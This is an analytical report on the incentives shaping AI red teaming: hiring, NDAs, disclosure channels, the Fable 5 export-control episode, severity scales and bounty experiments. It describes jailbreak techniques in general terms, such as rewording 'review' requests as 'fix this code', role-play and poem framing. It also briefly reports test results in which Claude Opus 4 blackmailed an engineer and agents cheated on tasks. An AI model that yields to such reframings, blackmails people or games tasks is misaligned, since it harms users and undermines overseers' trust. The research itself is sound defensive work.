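Some employers ask for public evidence of skill. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), an advertisement first posted in July, offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year. The lower figure is more than the total prize fund of Arena's October contest. The minimum qualifications include a public body of work, such as CVEs, blog posts or disclosed bounty reports. Applicants also need experience jailbreaking models and looking for non-obvious prompt injections in agents. Hirelala's *Red Team Engineer (Safeguards)*, an undated listing for a job with the same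 title, has the same requirement for public work.

That requirement puts some good researchers at a disadvantage. Someone who spent three years inside a company measuring how a chatbot affected its users might have nothing to show. However, Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some qualifications, and the job also covers problems such as payment fraud and account manipulation.

In an advertisement for another security role, Anthropic lists papers, conference talks, CVEs and bounty awards as advantages. The company also asks for a history of doing the "dirty work" that good results require, which might help someone whose best work got little attention. Anthropic lists experience with jailbreak attacks as a bonus for a software engineering job on its safeguards team.

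Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* job pays $110,000 to $185,000. The company asks for at least a year of relevant experience and a link to a portfolio, and it cares more about applicants' skills than their credentials. It considers experience competing in Arena a plus, along with red teaming that goes beyond prompt injection.

OpenAI seems to ask for less public proof. Its *Red Team Specialist* posting, for a cybersecurity job paying $198,000 to $320,000, does not mention publications or bounties among its requirements. The company wants people who can tell a failed benchmark from a real danger and who are interested in failures that standard evaluations may miss.

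The Rundown AI advertised a job leading OpenAI's work on automated red teaming, with the aim of finding the "least-covered weaknesses" early. Teal's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* listed a background in security research or red teaming as only "nice to have" for this job. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* mainly calls for expertise in biological and chemical risks.

OpenAI evidently values people who look for flaws where others don't. But its automated red teaming was to start with tasks that included finding jailbreaks for its cybersecurity and biology classifiers. For the role of *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, OpenAI also seeks someone to build worst-case demonstrations that make risks concrete. Someone who studies a subtle failure may still need a vivid example of it to do well in that job.

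Writing jailbreaks by hand may also become a less useful skill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI built an AI system to attack its own models and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want red teamers who can automate tests, but July AI, a small company, aims its *AI Red Teamer* advertisement at writers, storytellers and creative thinkers.

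These advertisements are a small, uneven sample. All come from companies, and government institutes may look for different evidence. They are also for red teamers, so one would expect them to emphasise attacks. A company that wanted to know how its chatbot affected people over a year would probably advertise for a social scientist or data analyst. To find out whether the job market favours people who study attacks, someone would have to count both kinds of vacancy.

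### Documented hires

Joey Melo is the best-documented case of someone hired from an AI contest. He was an ethical hacker at the security firm Packetlabs when he entered Pangea's contest in March 2025, mainly to learn about AI. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* reports that he spent the whole month on it, beat every level and joined Pangea as a red teamer in June. He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike. IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) reports that the contest had over 1,000 contestants and indirectly got him the job.

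Melo was already a professional, and he thinks his years of testing conventional systems helped him win. He might well have found a similar job without the contest.

Valen Tagliabue had a background in psychology. According to HackAPrompt, he took up AI red teaming in 2023 and won its first contest, which earned him over $5,000. He later won more than $23,000 in an Anthropic contest, where he was the first to beat all eight challenges, and he now does AI red teaming full time. Contest wins probably helped him more than they helped Melo, because Tagliabue had no security career to show employers.

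Contest organisers benefit from such stories, since they attract more contestants. They have no reason to publicise the winners who never got a job.

There is very little evidence on actual hiring decisions. It consists mainly of the cases of two named people, Gray Swan's round numbers, and job advertisements whose requirements recruiters may not enforce. None of it compares the applicants AI companies hired with those they turned down, so outsiders can't tell how much finding a jailbreak helps an applicant.

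An experiment could provide better evidence. Economists who study discrimination send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for one detail. Researchers could do the same with two fictitious applicants of similar ability, one known for a universal jailbreak and the other for a long study of bias. But the field has so few employers that it would be difficult to get a large enough sample.

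Researchers' beliefs about hiring may influence what they study as much as how companies actually hire. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* says that Arena builds the kind of record "that gets you hired". A student who reads this may spend evenings on jailbreaks even if recruiters hardly look at the results.

### People who attack models for fun

Some people were attacking language models before there was much of a career in it. Formal red teams for these models barely existed when Inie and colleagues interviewed attackers in the winter of 2022–23, and most of the interviewees did it in their own time. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described falling into a trance of trial and error and spending an hour or two on a question they had not really meant to pursue. A third, who used to perform improvised comedy, enjoyed publishing the results and playing along with the people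 who responded.

The interviewees worried about different kinds of harm. One wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the company's models under control. Another publicised prompt injection because developers shouldn't build some products without a fix for it. Several doubted that offensive remarks, which got much of the press attention, were the most harmful outputs. These interviewees were evidently thinking about danger, even if their attacks also drew attention.

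Some interviewees mentioned career motives. One hoped somebody would hire them, and another said that anyone who wanted to keep working in language processing had better understand these models quickly. Many also mentioned social credit when asked, and some may have been reluctant to admit how much they enjoyed the attention. But the interviewees were generally careful not to take credit for other people's ideas, which suggests that building a reputation was not their only motive.

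Hobbyists who attacked chatbots for amusement helped define what professionals would later do for a living. One professional red team had started with academic methods designed for models that output numbers. When it began testing models that output text, it had to build new tools and, like everyone else, looked to Twitter for ideas.

Some people still start jailbreaking models for fun. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, started because it amused him to see them fail, and later came to think the testing was important. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, he entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and made $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He already had a well-paid job, so he probably didn't do it mainly for the money.

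Enjoyment is a serious alternative to the career explanation because it draws people to many of the same attacks. Someone who tries a jailbreak sees the answer in seconds, and it is often funny enough to share. Few people would read a year of chat logs for fun. Hobbyists might therefore have concentrated on jailbreaks even without prizes or job offers.

The move to agents is a rough test of this. If people take part mainly for fun, many should lose interest as attacks become more work, while those who want a career should learn the new skills. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red team the leading models, although the prize fund of Arena's largest contest is more than seven times that of its first. Membership has not fallen, but he said it would have without a lot of work to keep people engaged. His account suggests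 that ease and enjoyment mattered to many early participants. However, he did not say who had lost interest, and some may have wanted to continue but lacked the technical skill.

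## How secrecy and reporting rules affect what is studied and seen

Public work helps researchers get jobs, so a rule that keeps findings private removes part of the reward for the research. Some researchers may study something else, while others do the work but can't talk about it. Suppose a student avoids studying biological jailbreaks because a non-disclosure agreement would rule out a paper, while a professional tester signs the agreement and finds three jailbreaks. Outsiders see no findings from either of them, although the agreement changed only the student's choice of topic.

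Secrecy rules complicate any test of whether career and hiring incentives shape which vulnerabilities researchers study. If a company dropped its NDA and the number of published jailbreaks of its models doubled, people might have started looking for more jailbreaks, or they might have found as many as before and published more of them.

### What to do with a serious jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe from experience the options for someone working alone who finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both would gain from channels that credit and pay outside testers, but Gleave also has a reason to be polite, because some of the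 companies they criticise give FAR.AI work.

| Option | Money | Public credit | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty program | Up to $35,000 (Anthropic) or $50,000 (OpenAI) | None without the company's consent | The company permits the testing but can enforce the NDA |
| Email to the developer | Usually none | Only if the researcher publishes later | Testing may break the usage rules, and protection is unclear |
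| Public post | None from the developer | Immediate | As for email, but with the evidence in public |

Of these options, only the private program pays. In return, the researcher has to accept the NDA and let the company judge the finding against criteria the researcher has not seen. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and correspondence. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

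In the earlier formula for return per week, an NDA reduces publication credit, P, to about zero and limits R to the good opinion of a few employees. A student might accept $50,000 in place of a paper, but gets neither if the company rejects the submission. People on the forum Hacker News raised this objection to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology contest. One person interested in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away because of NDAs.

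Reporting by email is less burdensome for the researcher but may achieve nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, but they received no acknowledgement and had no room to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

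Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 gives an email address for jailbreaks, so their claim that people outside the private programs have nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely is slightly too strong. But people who report conventional security flaws get much better terms. Anthropic promises to acknowledge their reports within three business days, supports their right to publish once it has confirmed the timing, and says it will never stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. It also promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. Since jailbreaks are out of scope, it is unclear whether any of these commitments apply to them.

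*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators among the main obstacles to fixing AI flaws. Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's rules. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a company suing someone over a jailbreak, and evaluators seem more likely to lose their accounts than to be sued.

Researchers get the most attention by posting a jailbreak publicly, but if it helps people make chemical weapons, criminals could use it before the developer fixes it. A conscientious researcher can therefore get credit more easily for a mild jailbreak, such as one that makes a model swear, than for a dangerous one. This may affect which jailbreaks people look for, and it certainly affects which ones the public sees.

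### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A jailbreak prompt and the answer it produces may both be dangerous, and blocking the jailbreak takes time. Some programs also test defences that aren't yet public, such as the classifiers that Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack. Testing firms keep secrets to protect their tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for leading models, withholds its test questions so that they don't end up in training data.

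These reasons justify hiding a working prompt, and perhaps hiding any description of a jailbreak until there is a fix, but they are weaker grounds for permanent silence. In conventional security, researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company made repairs, and could still tell other affected companies privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks, with prompts and harmful answers kept secret but a general account allowed after the fix. Even a general account can reveal a good deal. If a researcher announces that a model gave in when the request was written as a poem, other people can try the same method.

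Companies also have less respectable reasons to stay quiet. A successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises how well its models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may fear liability, because legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help people who later sue it for negligence. They suggest this could explain unanswered emails, but nobody outside xAI knows why it didn't reply to Barton-Cooper's.

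The companies also decide how severe each jailbreak is, usually by unpublished criteria. A finding that one developer considers serious may barely interest another. Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at many developers, but those developers still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies are inclined to understate severity. That is plausible, but finders are inclined to overstate it, since a severe jailbreak earns them more money and a better reputation.

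### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disagreement about severity led Anthropic to suspend two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, export controls prompted by the Amazon researchers' report barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

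In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the government reportedly reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

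Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues". It complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, and that a model prevented from doing it would be worse at fixing software.

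Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may not contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix is meant to stop. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and several older versions of Claude, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* quotes Moussouris telling *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to see the paper, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls without having read the paper. They could check that other models had similar abilities, but not what the researchers had shown.

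The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic also opened a channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's biology program remains closed, and attribute the difference to government pressure over cybersecurity, not to the severity of the risks. Another possible explanation is that companies can fix the software flaws a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

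### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began work on a common way to grade such findings. Anthropic's draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade combines four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
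- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add up the scores to get a grade, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak would take a long time to block. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but one that does so today would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

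Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak that led to the export controls would probably get CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale while still defending its handling of that jailbreak. An independent body could apply the same criteria with less conflict of interest. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system in November.

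On the discoverability score, a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the maximum. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know about. But if employers or bounty programs treated the score as a measure of achievement, a researcher who reported a jailbreak privately could get less credit than one who posted it publicly.

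The scale also measures only what an attacker gains. GPT-4o's flattery had no attacker, so it couldn't be graded at all.

### The consequences of a visible finding

One report kept Fable 5 from the public for nearly three weeks, and within a month it had led to a new classifier, a new reporting channel and a draft severity scale. A researcher could reasonably conclude that jailbreaking the next flagship model is a good way to make an impression. Companies could equally conclude that they should keep jailbreak reports away from outsiders.

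It is hard to tell how much the ease of demonstrating the jailbreak contributed to the government's reaction. Officials were already worried about AI and cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions on AI may be justified, suggested that the administration's hostility to Anthropic might have played a part. A failure can also prompt a fast reaction without an attack. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, once enough people had noticed the problem. In both cases, the failure was visible.

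### What companies see and publish

Employees of AI companies can see many failures that outsiders can't. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Staff with access to such records could find an attack that a criminal was already using. They could also look for a gradual change across thousands of conversations, if their employer wanted them to.

Companies publish some unflattering results, often in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Willison summarises the 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from May 2025. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. Without extra safeguards, it stopped 71% of prompt injections in a test of computer use, compared with 74% for an older model. But Anthropic did not publish results on nuclear risks. The US government evaluates those risks,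 and even Anthropic gets only high-level figures and guidance because the details are sensitive.

Much of the work behind a public summary can go unseen. Governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that these testers found no universal jailbreak. It described the other potential jailbreaks disclosed to the company as benign or minor, but did not say how many there were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, notes that their safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

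Outside testers can be secretive as well. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticised the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, in *HELM Safety* for publishing results on five models without naming them. Gray Swan now names the models in its tracker, which draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The results include how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a failure that is hard to establish from one transcript. But a published rate doesn't reveal the individual attacks behind it, so a count of published attacks would leave out most of those.

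A made-up example shows how far this could distort a count. Suppose outsiders publish 80% of what they find and companies publish 10%.

| | Jailbreaks | Systemic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Found by outsiders | 100 | 10 |
| Found in-house | 100 | 100 |
| Published by outsiders | 80 | 8 |
| Published by companies | 10 | 10 |
| Total published | 90 | 18 |

The public record contains five jailbreaks for every systemic failure, although the true ratio is 1.8 to 1. The ratios differ because companies find most of the systemic failures and publish little.

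NDAs can shift the ratio in the other direction. If they reduced the number of jailbreaks outsiders publish from 80 to 20, the total would be 30 jailbreaks and 18 systemic failures, or 1.7 to 1. This ratio would be close to the true one by luck, even though most of the findings would remain hidden.

Nobody knows how much research really goes to each type of vulnerability. Published counts may exaggerate the field's concentration on jailbreaks if companies do a lot of unpublished work on systemic failures. Yet the GPT-4o episode suggests companies don't always look for such failures, even when they have the data. Published counts probably underrepresent the most dangerous jailbreaks the most, because responsible researchers and the people who run private programs both have reason to keep those quiet.

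### FLARE-AI

A reporting system called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, could make more of these findings visible. Its developers first compared 12 existing systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The *FLARE-AI* paper also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so someone who wants to warn them all has to report it to each one separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

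FLARE-AI replaces this with one form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system accepts reports of every kind of flaw except those involving such material, which can be illegal to possess, and directs those reporters to the authorities. The reporter can download the finished report or choose which developers, government agencies and public databases should receive it.

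Researchers could report a flaw to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software repairs since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts review each report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, so someone who finds a jailbreak could get a credential that employers recognise without posting publicly or signing an NDA.

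The broad scope should help people who study failures without an attacker. A researcher who had measured GPT-4o's flattery could have reported that it had already harmed users, even after answering no to the question about bad intent. The report would be less likely to receive a CVE number, which normally identifies a particular flaw in a particular product. It might fit better in an incident database, where other researchers could at least count it.

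FLARE-AI does not pay people who report flaws, and it can't make a company respond. At its release, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Red teamers and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the developers fixed the problems these testers ran into. No one has yet measured whether the system leads people to report more flaws or different ones.

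## Ways to reward work on neglected failures

FLARE-AI gives people somewhere to report a slow or diffuse failure, but they still earn nothing for doing so. Several proposals would change the rewards. Companies could pay testers extra for finding something new, or offer bounties for bias and social harm. Reviewers could judge attacks by how much they help defenders, and funders and conferences could do more to support work that takes a long time. Of these proposals, extra pay for new findings has been tested the most carefully, and the results were disappointing.

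### Paying for novelty

People who test the same model tend to find the same flaws. A bonus for flaws nobody else has found would change M, the money term, and might lead testers to look for neglected ones. Google's AI bounties already include a multiplier for novelty.

The economists Rehse, Valet and Walter tested this on 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July, all in the United States and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025) describes both experiments, but it is an unfinished draft, full of notes about tables still to add, and in places it gives the number of participants as "over 200". Most of the figures below come from a fuller version, a chapter of Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

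Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. OpenAI's moderation tool scored every answer for harassment, from 0 to 1. The economists' software also scored novelty, by measuring how much each answer differed in meaning from the most similar answer anyone in the same group had already obtained. Earlier answers in the same chat didn't count, so people could refine an attack without being penalised for repeating themselves.

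The control group saw only the harassment score. The other group saw both scores, and the bonuses for each chat were

control group: B × h

novelty group: B × h × n

B is a fixed sum, and h and n are the harassment and novelty scores of the chat's best-paying answer. In the first experiment, n ranged from 0 to 1, so novelty pay could never exceed control pay for the same harassment score. In the second, n ranged from 1 to 2, so novelty pay could never be lower than control pay. If novelty pay had the same effect in both experiments, the amount of money probably didn't cause it.

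The economists multiplied each answer's harassment score by its novelty score on the 0 to 1 scale. They judged both groups by the answer with the highest product in each chat.

| | Control group | Novelty group |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| Experiment 2: harassment × novelty | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 |
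| Novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty pay lowered the combined score by about a fifth in each experiment, as harassment fell and novelty barely changed. One-sided tests of whether the control group did better give p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, but the economists had predicted the opposite. Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, give 0.050 and 0.074. So although the two experiments agree, each is fairly weak evidence that novelty pay does harm and better evidence that it didn't help.

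Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment the novelty group sent slightly fewer messages, but in the second, where it could earn more, both groups sent almost the same number and the gap remained. Walter thinks people struggled to pursue two goals at once. The same tactics did tend to work less well under novelty pay. In the first experiment, chats in which people tried to get the model to promote violence had an average harassment score of 0.23 in the novelty group and 0.35 in the control group.

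The second experiment paid participants more but gave them less reason to be original. On the first scale, raising an answer's novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 doubled the bonus. If the economists simply added 1 to each score in the second experiment, the same improvement raised the bonus by only 23%.

Novelty pay made people's messages only slightly more varied. The average distance of a message from the centre of its group's messages rose by about 0.3% in the first experiment and 0.2% in the second. People in the novelty group tried slightly fewer tactics per chat.

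Novelty pay looks better when harmless answers are left out. Among answers that scored at least 0.1 for harassment in the first experiment, the combined score averaged 0.197 with novelty pay and 0.172 without it. In the second experiment, novelty pay was clearly ahead only among answers above 0.75. Walter therefore recommends setting a minimum level of harm before rewarding novelty. That's sensible, but leaving out low-scoring answers makes the comparison unfair, because novelty pay affected which answers passed the threshold. If it made weak testers fail completely, the remaining answers would look better even though no one had improved. To test the recommendation, someone would have to rerun the experiment with the minimum built into the bonus.

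Training might do more than either kind of bonus. Hate speech was one of the most common tactics in both groups, apparently because people assumed that abusive messages would get abusive replies, but asking the model for more examples, or nastier ones, worked much better.

Paying for originality can work in other settings. In *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, a randomised trial, people who wrote creatively with an AI model's help produced more varied work as a group when the pay rewarded originality than when it rewarded quality alone. The same may not hold for jailbreaks, which have to get past a model's safeguards as well as be different.

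Testers can also easily game a novelty score. The economists' measure compares subject matter, so if earlier answers were about politics, an insult about sport would count as new even if the tester had used the same trick. Rando advised jailbreak authors to avoid that kind of variation. Automated systems have a related problem. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *DiveR-CT* that when software earns rewards for attacks unlike its previous ones, novelty stagnates as the record of past attacks grows.

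Even a perfect novelty score would have had a limited effect here, because every participant was looking for harassment. The experiments show how pay affects the search for different examples of one kind of failure, but not whether pay would persuade anyone to study another kind.

### Judging attacks by their use to defenders

Jailbreak papers usually report attack success rates, and reviewers give credit for high ones. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much an attack helps make a model safer. If conferences adopted such a measure, it would change P, the publication term.

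The method starts with a collection of attacks. A defender uses some of them to build a defence, then tests the defended model on attacks it hasn't seen. To build the defence, the defender might train the model on examples of the attacks or just put examples in its prompt. The test gives a safety score, v, for the set of attacks used to build the defence. The defender then repeats the process with other sets.

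To divide the credit, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the attacks to the defence one at a time and noting how much each improves the score. An attack's contribution depends on what is already there, so the formula averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for attack i, n is the number of attacks, and P is the set of attacks that come before i in a given order. The sum covers all n! orders.

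Suppose attacks A and B use fictional scenarios to exploit the same weakness, and attack C uses a rare language. With invented scores for illustration, a model scores 0 with no defences, 0.4 with defences built from A, B or both, and 0.2 with defences built from C alone. It scores 0.8 if the defences are built from C together with A, B or both.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
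| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

C gets the most credit, although it is the least useful attack on its own and might also have the lowest success rate. A reviewer who judged papers by success rate could accept the ones on A and B and reject the one on C.

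The full calculation requires much more computing as attacks are added, because ten attacks form 1,024 possible sets and twenty form more than a million. Zhou and colleagues therefore build defences from a sample of sets and train a small model to predict the results for the rest. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 200 sets were enough for fairly accurate predictions.

They also tested ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B to check whether success rates are a good guide to usefulness. They measured how useful each attack was by itself, which is simpler than calculating its Shapley value.

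| Attack | Success rate | Rank by success | Usefulness alone | Rank by usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed string of characters | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Role-play never worked on the undefended model, yet examples of it made a good defence. But ten attacks are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship. The usefulness scores in the table are also close together, so a small change could reorder them.

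In another test, Zhou and colleagues chose two or four attacks to use in defending Ministral-3-8B. The score weighted resisting jailbreaks at 80% and answering harmless requests at 20%. Without a defence, the model scored 0.196.

| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five tries) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
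| Most useful alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.854 | 0.940 |

The search was best at choosing four attacks, but choosing by success rate worked fairly well, and much better than choosing by individual usefulness. A conference that replaced success rates with a simple score for each attack's usefulness could therefore make worse choices than it does now. The attacks' value lies in their combination, which a reviewer judging a single paper can't see.

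Credit that depends on other people's work is also open to abuse. In the invented example, if only A and C existed, A's credit would be 0.5. Someone who then submitted B, a reworded copy of A, would get 0.23 and cut A's credit to 0.23 as well. Giving priority to the first submission would prevent this but bring back the race to publish first.

A more basic problem is that the measure rewards only attacks that defenders can learn from. An attack that no known defence could stop would earn nothing, even though it might be the finding a company most needed. Companies also keep their defences private, so an outside reviewer would have to calculate the score using substitute defences, which might change how the attacks rank.

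Zhou and colleagues have tested the measure but not yet how researchers would respond to being judged by it. They suggest it could extend to other problems, such as models that state falsehoods, but they apply it only to jailbreaks. For now, it could change which jailbreaks people study without drawing anyone towards systemic failures.

### Bounties for bias and social harm

A bounty for finding bias changes M for a failure that most programs exclude. Twitter held the first well-known contest of this kind in 2021. The previous year, Colin Madland, a doctoral student, noticed that the site's photo-cropping software favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts that other users ran their own experiments and the discussion became a public controversy within a weekend.

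Twitter published the code and, according to its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), gave people one week that summer to find further harms. Entrants had to combine numbers with a qualitative argument, and judges scored entries against a published rubric. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). That is less than OpenAI's safety program now offers for a single report.

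Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the cropping model favoured people who looked slim, young, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine. He used a computer to generate realistic faces, varied their features, and compared which versions the model favoured. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that other entrants found the model could crop out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

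Twitter's contest shows that people can demonstrate at least some low-visibility failures within a week, provided that a company releases the model. It is weaker evidence that the money attracted new effort. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team that ran the contest, said people had been doing such work for years without pay, so some entrants may have been paid for work they would have done anyway.

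Kulynych thought the contest left too little time for rigour, but saw this as partly an advantage, because a company could hear about a possible harm years before anyone proved it. He worried more about harms that come from a product's design. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because clickbait keeps people on the site, the company has no mistake to correct.

Twitter did not face that difficulty. It had started to show photographs uncropped in May, before the contest, according to its account in Machine Learning Times. The entrants were criticising software that the company had already decided to use less, which made their findings unusually easy to accept. The contest was also a one-off, and Twitter warned that its ordinary security program would close any report about bias as not applicable.

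The following year, Kenway, François and colleagues published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study for the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches harm caused by AI. They interviewed people who ran bounty programs and examined earlier attempts to extend bounties beyond security flaws. Rockstar Games, for example, had offered bounties for systematic errors in software that flags cheating players. They found no clear best practice, but concluded that bounties could help only if companies developed "digestive systems" for assessing reports and acting on them. They also wanted fair pay, legal protection and some guarantee of public disclosure. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) adds that they warned against excluding people from fields other than computer science.

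Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* cites a forecast by the research firm Forrester that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. Several later efforts came from outside the large companies. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, who had run the Twitter contest, founded a group to hold more contests. In its profile on OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation site, the group says the Twitter contest drew entrants from nine countries. Penn State University held a four-day contest for students and staff, who submitted more than 80 prompts that produced biased answers, according to Penn State's *Center for Socially Responsible AI announces winners of 'Bias-a-thon' held last November*.

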